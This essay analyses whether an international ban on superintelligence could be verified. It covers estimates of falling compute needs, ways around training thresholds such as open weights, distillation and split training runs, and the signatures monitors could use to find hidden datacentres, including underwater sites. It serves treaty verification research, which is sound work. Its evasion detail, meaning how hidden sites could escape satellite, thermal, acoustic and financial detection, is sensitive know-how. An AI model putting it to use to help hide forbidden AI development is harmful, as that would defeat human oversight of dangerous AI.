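Another objection is that a far better method would be worth a fortune, so somebody would have found it by now. Byrnes associates this argument with Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, and concedes that valuable technologies rarely turn up many years later than they could have. But suitcases went without wheels for a long time, and nobody has proved the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers, despite a million-dollar prize. These examples make a late discovery believable, but they give no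 reason to expect one within a particular treaty's lifetime.

A subtler objection, also associated with Christiano, is that even a real breakthrough would start out weak and improve step by step. Byrnes replies that something would have to hold the improvement back, and he cannot think what. A reader commenting on his essay suggests that early versions might need a thousand times as much compute as a human lifetime of learning, and that researchers would take a while to remove the waste. The commenter therefore expects that, more than a year before anyone can train a superintelligence on a gaming card, somebody will use a much bigger cluster to train an AI that automates large parts of AI research.

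Byrnes and the commenter also draw different lessons from AlphaZero, a program that learned chess and Go by playing against itself. Byrnes takes it as a sign that a system that can reach human level will surpass it with little extra work. The commenter estimates that going from a skilled player to one far above the best human took 30 to 300 times more compute.

If the commenter is right, monitors have a chance. The expensive version would take 6×10²⁵ FLOP, a thousand times the 6×10²² in the table and about an eighth of Grok 4's training compute. A run of that size needs thousands of chips for months, and an agreement could forbid it. Researchers would then have to develop the cheap version without building the expensive one first. They might still manage it through small experiments, but they would have less to learn from and less reason to believe the method worked.

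The record of AI since 2020 also counts against Byrnes. Frontier language models have improved as developers used far more compute, and nobody has matched them with a handful of chips. Byrnes replies that a trend within one method cannot predict how much compute another will need. A 2020 study found that two kinds of neural network, LSTMs and transformers, improved along different curves as they were made larger. His reply is fair, but nobody has measured a curve for the low-compute method he has in mind, so the case for it rests only on the analogy with the brain.

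His case depends heavily on his belief that language models will never become capable of superintelligence. He doesn't defend this belief, but says people will find out quite soon. He expected the models to remain useful research tools, in the same class as programming software. The AI-led research that OpenAI and Anthropic reported in September 2026 already looks like more than that, though people still supervise it and set its direction. If language models keep improving, the most likely route to a dangerous AI is still the expensive one that monitors can see. The models might also help somebody find the cheap method sooner, in which case an agreement that stops frontier models from improving would delay that discovery too.

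### What an agreement would have to prevent

A group that builds a forbidden AI in secret needs a method, a training run and machines to run the result. Monitors can stop it by denying it any one of these, but they can hardly hope to deny it the machines for running the model, because a few hundred chips may be enough and the world has many millions.

Most verification proposals therefore focus on training. An article in the magazine Persuasion argues that governments could monitor and enforce a ban on superintelligence because advanced AI is the product of "a large industrial process". That is true of current methods, but gradual gains in efficiency will weaken the argument, and a discovery of the kind Byrnes expects would invalidate it almost at once.

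Discovery is the hardest of the three to prevent because it only has to happen once, and the people who make the discovery may not be the ones who break the limits. A university group could publish the method in good faith, and Byrnes thinks tens of thousands of actors around the world could then train a superintelligence. If there were 20,000 of them and one in a hundred wanted to try, monitors would be looking for 200 projects with perhaps ten chips each.

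To cover this case, an agreement has to restrict research as well as chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft by Scher and colleagues, would restrict both. Byrnes thinks controls on this kind of research are so unlikely that discussing them is a waste of time. Many of the people looking for a successor to language models have convinced themselves that their work contributes to safety, and he expects them to convince regulators too. He also notes that the United States once restricted the export of an algorithm, but it spread anyway and the restrictions were ruled unconstitutional.

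Monitors might also have very little time. Byrnes expects at most two years between the new method first looking impressive and superintelligence, and he does not rule out that a single training run could take it from unimpressive to superintelligent. In that case, monitors who waited for a striking demonstration before acting could have only days to respond.

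## How the compute needed for a given capability falls

Developers need less compute every year to repeat what others have done, even if the low-compute method that Byrnes expects never appears. They improve their algorithms, choose better training data and learn from existing models. Each gain makes a fixed compute threshold slightly less effective, so how long the threshold stays useful depends on how fast the gains add up. Published estimates of the yearly reduction in compute range from about threefold to sixtyfold.

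### Measuring the fall

If one model needed 10²⁴ FLOP to reach a certain test score in 2024, and another reached it with 10²³ FLOP in 2025, algorithmic progress that year was tenfold. Direct comparisons like this are rare because many developers keep their compute figures secret, and because a test stops being informative once most models get nearly everything right.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that the compute needed to reach a given score for predicting the next word halved about every eight months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of roughly 5 to 14 months. That is a 2.8-fold fall each year, which people usually round to three. The estimate uses more than 200 results from 2012 to 2023 on two standard collections of text. It covers only pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text,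 and leaves out gains from later stages, such as practice in step-by-step reasoning.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) puts 179 models on a single scale by combining their scores on 38 tests. It assumes that a model's capability C depends on its training compute F as C = k ln F + b, where k is how much capability rises with compute and b is the quality of the algorithms and data. If b rises by Δb in a year, a developer can reach the same C with e^(Δb/k) times less compute.

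The estimate of k comes from comparing models of different sizes within three generations of Meta's Llama models, because each generation shared one training recipe. The average k was 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell each year by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6. But this k is based on only twelve models, and the newest generation gave a much lower value than the other two, which would put the factor at about 20. Allowing for such differences, the factor ranged from 1, meaning no progress, to 50.

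The highest estimate comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). It estimates how quickly the compute needed for a capability falls once one model has reached it. For each of a series of scores on an index of ten tests, Scher found the first model to reach that score and every later model that did so with less compute than any before, then fitted a line through them. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold on an average that Scher weighted by his own judgement of the data.

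Catching up is easier than leading because a follower knows the goal is achievable, can read some of the leader's methods and can train on the leader's outputs. Ho and Denain's team tried to exclude models trained on another model's outputs, but Scher included them because most followers can train this way. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026) found a similar split, with the compute needed for modest capabilities falling by a factor of up to 8,000 over the period it studied, while progress at the frontier came mainly from using more compute.

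Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, who also worked on the 2025 estimate of sixfold, criticised Scher's method. The lines for individual scores fell by between 2-fold and 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that a few unusual models can largely determine the result. Newer models may also look better than they are because developers tune them to the tests. Still, Shah agreed that threefold is too low an estimate for catching up. Asked how little compute a model would need to match a certain 2025 DeepSeek model a year later, Scher forecast about 20 times less than the original and Shah about 13 times less.

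*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* also checks the trend against two models from the Chinese Qwen series, released seven and a half months apart. The newer model scored higher with about a tenth of the training compute, which is equivalent to a fall of about 40-fold a year. However, it cost more to use because it writes far more text before it answers.

Other evidence points to slower progress. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) took the best score earlier models had achieved at each level of pre-training compute as a limit, and checked whether later models beat it. On four of six tests the old limits still described the newer models well, but in mathematics the limit kept rising. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), better algorithms cut the price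 of running openly available models of a fixed ability by a factor of about 3.2 a year, after excluding the effect of cheaper hardware.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between twofold and fiftyfold. That range is too wide to plan a treaty around. Its middle and upper parts seem more relevant for a violator copying an existing capability, because the lowest estimates leave out the later stages of training and the use of other models' outputs.

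### What sixteen chips could do

Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their peak speed would perform about 2×10²³ FLOP in a year. They would fit in two ordinary servers and draw roughly 18 kilowatts. Grok 4's training took about 5×10²⁶ FLOP, or 2,500 times as much. If the compute needed for the same capability falls by a factor of r each year, it will reach 2×10²³ FLOP after log(2,500)/log(r) years. The table also shows the wait for a group with a thousand H100s, which could perform about 1.3×10²⁵ FLOP in a year.

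| Annual fall in compute needed | Basis | Wait with 16 H100s | Wait with 1,000 H100s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3× | Pre-training, 2012 to 2023 | 7.1 years | 3.3 years |
| 6× | Leading models on many tests | 4.4 years | 2.1 years |
| 10× | Epoch AI's best guess | 3.4 years | 1.6 years |
| 16× | Catching up, median | 2.8 years | 1.3 years |
| 60× | Catching up, weighted average | 1.9 years | 0.9 years |

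Each figure is the wait before the group could start a training run that takes a further year.

The calculation assumes that the rate stays constant for years, even under an agreement that restricts AI development. It also assumes that the forbidden capability is no greater than Grok 4's. If the capability would need 100 times as much compute with today's methods, the wait grows by 4.2 years when the compute needed falls threefold a year, and by 1.1 years when it falls sixtyfold. The high rates might not apply to a capability that nobody has built yet, because they describe developers copying one that already exists.

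Some of the starting figures are high, which makes the waits longer and so helps the monitors. Epoch AI notes that GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with about a fifth of the training compute. Starting from GPT-5 cuts the longest wait in the table from 7.1 years to 5.7. Hardware also gets cheaper, so the same sum buys more computing power later.

Even on the slowest estimate, a very small group could therefore train a model as capable as Grok 4 in less than a decade. Grok 4 is not a seed AI, so this does not mean a small group could build one by then. But an agreement meant to last for decades cannot assume that training a model as capable as today's best will always require a large site.

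### Ways around a training threshold

A violator may not need to train the model. Some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers that training produced, and anyone can download and run them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* estimated in late 2025 that the nearest Chinese company was about six months behind the leading American companies. Z.ai's GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, trailed the best closed models by a similar margin on hacking tests. If the lag stays near six months and developers keep publishing, an agreement that starts six months after a company trains a dangerous model may be too late to stop a similar one from being published.

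Published weights are easy to store and copy. Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, writes that the leading open models are around one terabyte, small enough to fit on a portable drive, and that a few chips can run a model that took 10,000 or more chips to train.

A violator can also train a smaller, weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which researchers call distillation. The smaller model then doesn't have to learn everything from raw text. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early example that kept 97 per cent of the original model's performance and needed about 3 per cent of the compute. A rule that counts only the smaller model's training would leave out the much larger run that made it possible.

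Distillation does little to help a violator go beyond the strongest existing model. It is therefore most dangerous when others are allowed to have more capable models than the violator, for instance when an agreement lets approved laboratories keep such models and sell access to them.

Using more compute at inference is a third way around the threshold. A reasoning model writes out many intermediate steps before it answers, and it often does better when it can write more. Epoch AI cites an estimate that the first reasoning models gained as much on science and mathematics tests as they would have from ten times more training compute. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* describes the opposite trade, in which developers use 10 to 100 times more training compute to cut inference compute about tenfold. A developer below the threshold could, within limits, make up for a smaller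 training run by using more compute at inference.

Scher thinks inference costs matter little for catastrophic risks, because a determined group can spend far more. In one study, AI-written attacks on computer systems cost about $24 per success. Shah replied that costs do matter for the hardest tasks models can manage today. Shah is probably closer to right about seed AI, since AI research takes far more work than a single attack. Barnett argues that if dangerous results need a great deal of inference, monitoring would be easier, because only large clusters could produce them and an agreement would already monitor those.

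### Whether better algorithms need large experiments

Better algorithms come from experiments, which need chips. If the important experiments need a large number of chips, a limit on compute also slows the algorithmic progress that undermines the limit, and the waits in the table are too short.

Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* presents work by a University of Chicago team that supports this view. The team reviewed the literature, ran some small tests, and found that the largest past advances needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate.

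Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* by training old and new designs at several sizes. The older design, the LSTM, reads text one word at a time. The newer one, the transformer, was introduced in 2017 and is the basis of today's language models. The transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a modest level of performance, and 29 times less to reach a better one. The advantage grew with scale, and the team estimated that it would reach several hundred times at 2023 compute budgets.

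Most of the other improvements Gundlach and colleagues tested were small. Together these gave less than a tenfold gain, and the gain was about the same at every scale. They estimate that two changes, which help more at larger scales, account for 88 per cent of the progress they could explain between 2012 and 2023, measured on a logarithmic scale. Someone training tiny models throughout that period might have gained only about 20-fold, against more than 3,000-fold for someone at the frontier. The team concludes that limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress.

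Their largest figures are extrapolations from experiments thousands of times smaller than the runs they describe. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) lists measurements at several scales among the data researchers still need. The study also stops in 2023, when nearly all leading language models were already transformers, so it cannot explain the rapid catching up that Scher measured from 2023 to 2025. Epoch AI's account suggests that better training data and distillation contributed a good deal to that catching up.

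The best evidence on the other side comes from *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025), which lists 36 pre-training innovations behind two leading open models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and adds up the compute used in the paper that introduced each one. A quarter of the innovations needed almost no compute because they were faster ways of doing the same calculation. A cap of eight H100s per research group would still have allowed about half of the 36.

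Barnett's total leaves out failed experiments, earlier work and later tests at full size, so discovery took more compute than it shows. But researchers under a cap would use compute more sparingly and look for ideas that need less of it. His count also gives every innovation equal weight, although Gundlach and colleagues found that a couple of them produced most of the gain. If those few had been the ones that needed the most compute, a cap that blocked half the innovations could have blocked nearly all the progress.

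Developing the transformer took little compute, however. Barnett estimates that all the experiments in the original paper took 4×10¹⁹ FLOP. One H100 running at 40 per cent of its peak speed could repeat them in 28 hours. The researchers used a single machine with eight older chips. The transformer's advantage is greatest at large scale, but it was already clear at small scale.

By contrast, a group limited to small experiments might have taken much longer to make the second change. In 2020 a team led by Jared Kaplan published rules for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data. The rules put too little compute into data, and later researchers traced the mistake partly to the small size of the models in the team's experiments.

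In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) used spending data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024 to study whether researchers' labour can replace research compute. If it can, a capped project could make up for missing chips with more people or AI agents. They measured this with the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input readily replaces the other and near 0 when extra amounts of one are useless without more of the other.

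Whitfill and Wu's first model, which counts compute directly, gave an elasticity of 2.58. Their second, which counts how many experiments near frontier scale a company can run, gave −0.10, indistinguishable from zero. Depending on the model, the same data imply that labour can replace compute easily or hardly at all. The second model fits the idea that useful experiments must grow with the AI models, but it relies heavily on a guess about the ratio of research to training compute. Whitfill and Wu had a figure for only one company in one year, and applied it to every company and year.

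A compute limit would probably slow algorithmic progress without stopping it, and how much it did so would depend largely on how low the limit was. The compute used to develop a typical algorithmic innovation has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Barnett expects it to reach 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028, using about a thousand H100s. A ban on single training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would still allow most such research, because his figure is the total for all the runs in a paper.

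### Lowering the threshold

If algorithms keep improving, the parties can lower the threshold to match. The next table starts from 10²⁴ FLOP, the level above which Scher and colleagues' draft would ban training. For each lower threshold, it shows how soon the parties would have to adopt it to keep the same capability out of reach, and how much hardware would be needed to reach it in a year at 40 per cent of peak speed.

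| Threshold (FLOP) | Hardware needed to reach it in a year | Date at 3× a year | Date at 10× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 79 H100s | Start | Start |
| 10²³ | 8 H100s | 2.1 years | 1 year |
| 10²² | 1 H100 | 4.2 years | 2 years |
| 10²¹ | 1 gaming card (RTX 4090) | 6.3 years | 3 years |

Each step extends the rule to more people who have nothing to do with frontier AI. A cluster of 79 H100s might belong to a university or a young company, and there are few enough of those for inspectors to visit. Eight H100s fit in one standard server, which a hospital might use to analyse scans. At 10²¹ FLOP, the rule would apply to a gaming computer. Inspectors would have to check far more machines, and almost everything they found would be lawful.

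A threshold on total compute also sets no time limit, so a group with half the chips can reach the same total by running them twice as long. To catch slow runs, monitors have to watch clusters smaller than those in the table, which Barnett warns makes tracking harder and more intrusive. He thinks compute limits would probably become unworkable if a single consumer card were ever enough to train a catastrophically dangerous model.

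The parties would also have to agree on each reduction, even though estimates of progress differ by a factor of 20. Daley expects disputes over when better algorithms have made a threshold obsolete. Some people would object because they see real flaws, and others because they want the agreement to fail. A fixed timetable of reductions would avoid a new negotiation every year, but it could easily be too slow or needlessly strict.

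### Keeping methods and weights secret

Slowing the spread of new methods would reduce the need to lower thresholds. Secrecy already slows it somewhat. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* found that some developers needed up to 61 times as much compute as others to reach the same capability, while improvements shared across the industry had cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.5. Some of that 61-fold gap presumably comes from knowledge that companies keep secret.

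Limits on publication would hinder a private group more than a state. A private group depends on what it can read, while a government with a leading AI company on its territory can ask the company's engineers. No one can withdraw what is already public, and both large companies and small groups are still publishing ways to train models across separate sites. Secrecy would also make verification harder, because monitors cannot tell how low the compute threshold needs to be if developers hide their best methods.

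Securing the weights of the strongest models would keep violators from getting a finished system, and tighter control over who may use those models would make distillation harder. Both measures have to be in place before a leak. Barnett points out that ordinary training leaves many copies of a model on different chips, along with saved versions from earlier stages. Nobody yet knows how to prove to another state that every copy has been deleted, and a developer could keep a copy more easily than a thief could steal one.

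## Finding an undeclared datacentre

The case for verification depends on a large AI project leaving signatures and on monitors being able to tell them from ordinary activity. Both conditions are hardest to meet when a party omits a datacentre from the list it gives the monitors, who then have to find the building before they can check what its chips are doing.

### What access each method needs

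*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation each requires. Five need no consent from the suspected country: remote sensing, energy monitoring, customs data, financial intelligence and reports from whistleblowers. Three are inspections of datacentres, chip factories and AI developers, which a country has to let inspectors enter. The last two depend on features that manufacturers would build into chips to report a chip's location or signal a forbidden use.

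The methods that need no consent matter most for an undeclared site, because inspectors could not visit every candidate building and need a reason to choose one. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) cites a 2023 estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 datacentres above 10 megawatts, which is probably an undercount. The New START treaty between the United States and Russia allowed 18 inspections a year. At that rate, visiting each datacentre once would take between 19 and 74 years. The Chemical Weapons Convention is a more useful model, because a party that suspects a violation can call for an inspection at short notice.

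Features built into chips would help only if the hidden chips had them, and the advanced chips already in circulation do not. So a search would usually start with satellite images and records, followed by a request to enter the site.

### From chips to megawatts

Most of a datacentre's physical signatures follow from the electricity it uses. An H100 chip draws about 0.7 kilowatts, and the servers and network around it add more. Koopmanschap and Barten allow 1 kilowatt per chip in total. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) allows 1.5. The table uses a middle figure of 1.3. It also shows what the same computing capacity would draw three years later if performance per watt keeps rising 1.6-fold a year, a trend that *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* takes from Epoch AI.

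| Capacity (H100e) | Power now | Power three years later | Comparable use of the present amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 21 kW | 5 kW | About 19 American homes |
| 1,000 | 1.3 MW | 0.3 MW | A large hospital or cold-storage warehouse |
| 10,000 | 13 MW | 3.2 MW | About 12,000 American homes |
| 100,000 | 130 MW | 32 MW | Nearly twice the average American cryptocurrency mine |
| 500,000 | 650 MW | 160 MW | More than the largest American cryptocurrency mine |

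The trend in efficiency roughly matches Epoch AI's projection for one site. According to Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, that datacentre has about 199,000 H100e on 237 megawatts, and should have 904,000 on 395 megawatts by the third quarter of 2028. Computing power per megawatt would therefore grow about 1.65-fold a year. A violator would need new chips to benefit from this growth, because chips hidden before an agreement began would keep drawing as much power as they do now.

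Datacentres of these sizes are not rare, and most are used for work other than AI. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* cites a 2024 estimate that more than 80 per cent of datacentre power went to uses other than AI. Monitors who find an unexplained datacentre therefore have to establish whether it is used for AI.

### Construction and cooling equipment

A large datacentre is easiest to notice during construction. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* puts the usual time from concept to opening at 18 to 30 months. Satellite images over that period show cleared land, then foundations, a steel frame and a roof, and finally the electrical and cooling equipment. Even free images from Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites, in which each pixel is ten metres wide, can show land clearing.

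Such images can contradict what a company says. A developer in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, announced on 21 April 2025 that the steel structures of its new datacentre were complete, but an image from 3 April showed that parts of the foundations were still missing. Photographs taken from an aeroplane that month showed 35 gas turbines at Musk's Colossus datacentre in Memphis, which had been offered permits for 15.

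The analysts already knew where both sites were. The Federation of American Scientists considers satellite images poorly suited to finding datacentres from scratch, because the main halls may look too much like other large buildings. A warehouse can also be big, pale and flat-roofed, although it usually has trucks and loading areas around its edges.

Written records can narrow the search. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how researchers read that Amazon had datacentres in Madison County, Mississippi, and looked through satellite images of the county. They found a large area of newly cleared land, then confirmed the match by comparing the buildings with an Amazon site in Indiana. Developers also normally need an air-quality permit because backup generators burn diesel, and the application may give the number of buildings and the generators' total power.

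Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers* had catalogued 75 sites by August 2026, mainly from public sources. Epoch AI estimates that as of 3 December its database covered 46 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent interval of 30 to 79 per cent. That is a good result for a research institute, but many of the companies behind these sites announce their projects and file for permits. A state breaking an agreement could keep its project out of public files.

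Epoch AI recognises a finished AI datacentre by the cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and electrical substation outside the building. Factories and warehouses may have one or two of these, but seldom all three on the same scale. Estimates based on the cooling equipment can be quite accurate. At one Google building in Omaha, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Their model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts, almost exactly the figure implied by a permit.

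Some datacentres lack this signature even though nobody is trying to hide them. Amazon's standard design has no obvious fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's AI chips. Epoch AI expects that design to become less practical as chips draw more power in less space.

Cooling equipment also becomes less distinctive as a site gets smaller. Koopmanschap and Barten calculate that 10,000 H100e would fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres and would normally need cooling towers or a large chiller plant. A row of towers beside a building that small would look odd, because in the United States only 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. But towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 megawatts, so a site that uses less power would probably not have them.

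A site with 1,000 H100e would probably use air-cooled chillers, which are common on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets. A hundred H100e would fit in a 12-metre container cooled by the kind of air-conditioning unit found on 43 per cent of American commercial buildings.

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that satellites reliably detect datacentres above about 10 megawatts. They rely on a test by the researcher Joshua Clymer, whose program recognised every datacentre above that size in its sample and missed all four below it. They acknowledge that this is thin evidence for a general limit. Recognising known datacentres is also easier than searching a whole country. If a program wrongly flagged 1 per cent of a million large buildings, monitors would have 10,000 false alarms to check. This may be partly why the Federation of American Scientists is less optimistic about searching from scratch.

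### Electricity and heat

An electricity company may notice a datacentre that looks ordinary from above, because a busy datacentre draws nearly the same amount of power around the clock, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. Cryptocurrency mines, smelters, paper mills, chip factories, telephone exchanges and cold-storage warehouses also draw steady power, so a constant load of 10 megawatts in the company's records does not by itself show that the customer is running AI. A 100-kilowatt site could pass unnoticed among the millions of commercial customers in the United States.

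If the government itself is the violator, foreign monitors can see these records only with its consent or through espionage. They might still learn something by comparing a region's electricity use with its declared industry. Wasil and colleagues mention economists who similarly compared China's energy consumption with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. However, a few tens of megawatts would easily go unnoticed in regional totals.

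A site with its own power plant may not appear in the electricity company's records, but the plant may still be visible, as the turbines in Memphis were.

Chips turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which infrared cameras can record. SatVu, which sells satellite images, published a thermal image of an American datacentre in which the warmth of the chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts are active. Its newest satellite, launched in March 2026, can distinguish features 3.5 metres across. Drones can take similar images at close range. SynMax's *From land clearing to thermal signatures* (2026) describes a drone flight over a New Jersey datacentre to check whether it was running, after reports that it would open in late 2025.

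Infrared images are good for showing when a finished building goes into use, which is difficult to tell from ordinary photographs. They cannot show what the chips are calculating, because a cryptocurrency mine that draws 50 megawatts gives off as much heat as an AI datacentre that draws the same power.

Other sensors pick up vibration from fans and compressors, or noise and electromagnetic emissions from the equipment. They must be near the site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but are little use for searching a whole country. Koopmanschap and Barten think they would be most helpful with underground sites, where cameras show very little.

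### Network links, purchases and money

For a single site, network traffic is probably the weakest of these signatures. Training moves huge amounts of data between chips, but nearly all of it stays on the datacentre's internal network. Intelligence agencies that monitor outside connections would find only occasional downloads of data and software, or uploads of a saved model, and many businesses move large files in the same way.

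Purchases are easier to trace. Customs records might show that a country is importing far more AI chips than its declared datacentres need. A cloud company expanding lawfully could also cause this excess, so somebody has to check where the chips went. The United States already makes such checks on arms exports. Under its Blue Lantern programme, State Department officials look into a sale before the licence is granted and again after delivery.

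Customs data reveal little about a country that makes its own chips. A register that tracks every chip from the factory onwards could help to close this gap. Suppliers of other specialised datacentre equipment also keep records, which *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) includes among the supplementary sources that might point to a hidden site.

Banks and investors may notice the money spent on an undeclared datacentre. Epoch AI estimates that a datacentre costs about $38 billion per gigawatt of computing hardware. At that rate, a site with 100,000 H100s would cost roughly $4.9 billion, a site that draws 10 megawatts $380 million, and a cluster of 16 chips $800,000. American banks report suspicious transactions to the Treasury. In the early 2010s, one such report led to the discovery of an international bribery scheme and the seizure of more than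 $100 million.

A government could pay for the largest of these sites out of a secret military budget, and $800,000 is an ordinary amount for a company to spend on servers.

Baker and colleagues regard satellite images, supplier records, financial audits and inspections of suspect sites as supplements to stronger methods, because a determined state could evade each of them. They add that evasion may create new evidence. For example, a state that wanted to hide a datacentre from satellites might have to hire one of the few companies with the necessary engineering experience, whose staff could report it.

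### Datacentres on the seabed

Their example is a datacentre under the sea, which Teague and colleagues have since studied in detail. They reviewed existing underwater datacentres and asked whether a much larger one could support a training run on 100,000 H100e. They then calculated how easily monitors could detect it. They relied on published figures and rough calculations, and ran no trials at sea.

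Existing underwater datacentres are much smaller than a large training run would require. Microsoft's Project Natick kept 864 servers in a steel cylinder 36 metres down off Orkney from 2018 to 2020, drawing 240 kilowatts. Microsoft formally ended the project in 2024. Highlander, in China, is the only company now running underwater datacentres commercially. A run on 100,000 H100e would need 150 to 200 megawatts and 75 to 100 containers, each drawing more power than any fully submerged container that outsiders have verified.

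Power and cooling would be manageable, since undersea cables already carry more electricity than this and the sea would carry away the heat. Repairs would be much harder. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, it had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, about one every three hours. If faults rise in proportion to the number of chips, a run on 100,000 would have one about every half hour.

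Many repairs require someone to clean or reconnect a cable by hand. Natick's underwater servers failed at about an eighth of the rate of similar servers on land, partly because their cylinder was filled with dry nitrogen, but nitrogen does not prevent faults in optical connections. Teague and colleagues conclude that only a state with ample resources could manage such a run, and that it would lose a lot of time and money.

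Thermal satellites would probably miss the site once it was running. The warming of the water, ΔT, is roughly

ΔT = P / (c × v × w × d)

where P is the heat released per second, c is the heat needed to warm a cubic metre of seawater by one degree, v is the speed of the current, w is the width of the site and d is the depth of water that mixes. For 200 megawatts, a current of 0.5 metres per second, a width of 100 metres and a mixing depth of 10 metres, the result is 0.1°C. Sea-surface temperatures naturally vary by 0.3 to 0.5°C, so this would not stand out. In very calm water, Teague and colleagues calculate a rise of 0.7 to 2.4°C, which satellites might detect.

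Sound is slightly more promising. Electrical transformers hum at 100 or 120 hertz, depending on the country's mains supply. An underwater microphone would probably have to be within 5 to 20 kilometres of the site to pick this up. A country's territorial waters extend 22 kilometres from the coast. Ships, wind farms and pumping stations hum at the same frequencies, so monitors would need further evidence. An underwater vehicle with sonar could map the site in a few passes, but this would be so intrusive that Teague and colleagues think an agreement should expressly allow it.

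Satellite cameras and radar cannot show containers 30 metres underwater, but they are much more useful during construction. About 60 ships worldwide can lay undersea cables, and perhaps only 20 to 30 of them can lay the large power cables that such a site needs. Commercial ships carry transponders that broadcast their position, and radar images can help to identify ships that have switched theirs off. Perhaps only 20 to 30 shipyards can build the containers.

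Monitors would miss this evidence if the work finished before the agreement began, but frequent repairs would still bring ships back to the same place. Teague and colleagues therefore consider the seabed a less likely hiding place than an underground site or an ordinary-looking industrial building, where technicians can reach the hardware. Searching on land deserves priority when monitors have limited resources.

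### Training across several sites

A large training run can be split across more than one building. In ordinary training on many chips, each group of chips works on a different part of the data and calculates how the model's numbers should change. The groups combine their changes after every step so they all continue from the same model. Combining changes this often requires very fast connections between the groups.

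Distributed training can reduce the bandwidth needed between sites by having each site take many steps on its own copy of the model before they exchange updates. Suppose a model has a trillion two-byte parameters and each step takes ten seconds. Sending a full update after every step requires 1.6 terabits per second. Sending one every 500 steps requires an average of 3.2 gigabits per second, which makes the links between sites a much weaker signature. But the copies drift apart between exchanges, so the run may need more compute to reach the same result.

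Google has already trained a model across several datacentres using its own fast network. For Gemini Ultra, it combined groups of 4,096 chips that exchanged updates at every training step. Outsiders estimate that it used 12 to 19 groups, or roughly 49,000 to 78,000 chips. By late 2024, researchers had made substantial progress on training with less frequent exchanges, but mostly in small academic experiments.

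*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* expected that splitting a run among many sites would work on a large scale, with losses that a state could accept. As an illustration, it describes a run split among 20 sites that costs 30 per cent more than the same run at one site. The extra cost of a real frontier run could be quite different, but even if the cost doubled, a state that badly wanted the result might pay it.

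Splitting makes each site much harder to find. Five thousand H100s draw about 6 megawatts, as much as 5,500 American homes, so each site would be too small for Clymer's program to recognise. But monitors have 20 sites to look for, and finding one may lead them to the rest. If each site has an independent 10 per cent chance of discovery, monitors have an 88 per cent chance of finding at least one. If the chance per site is 1 per cent, they have an 18 per cent chance.

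The chances of detecting each site may not be independent. If all 20 sites have the same design and it looks like an ordinary building in satellite images, monitors could miss every one. If a single buyer ordered all the equipment, monitors could find several sites from one invoice.

The project still needs about 130 megawatts and nearly $5 billion in total, and more if splitting it across sites makes training less efficient. It also needs technicians at every site, any of whom might reveal it. Distributed training therefore weakens methods that look for one unusual building much more than methods that add up a country's purchases.

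### How large a site monitors can find

Monitors can probably find a single site with 100,000 H100e or more. It would draw about 130 megawatts, cost billions of dollars and normally take well over a year to build, so monitors would have several independent chances to notice it. Koopmanschap and Barten agree that such a site would be difficult to hide, though they do not rule out that a state could do it.

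Monitors would find most datacentres of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e if nobody was hiding them, but they could not be confident that there were no hidden ones. Detection could be easier or harder than this, because intelligence agencies may have better methods than the published research describes, and the 10-megawatt limit comes from one small test.

The chance of detection drops sharply below 10,000 H100e. One hidden site of that size would not quickly match the current frontier. Running at an average of a third of their peak speed, 10,000 H100s would need almost five years to repeat the computation used for Grok 4. But whether satellites can find a site depends on how much power it uses, and chips are becoming more efficient. If performance per watt rises 1.6-fold a year, a site that now holds 10,000 H100e could hold about 40,000 in three years without using more electricity.

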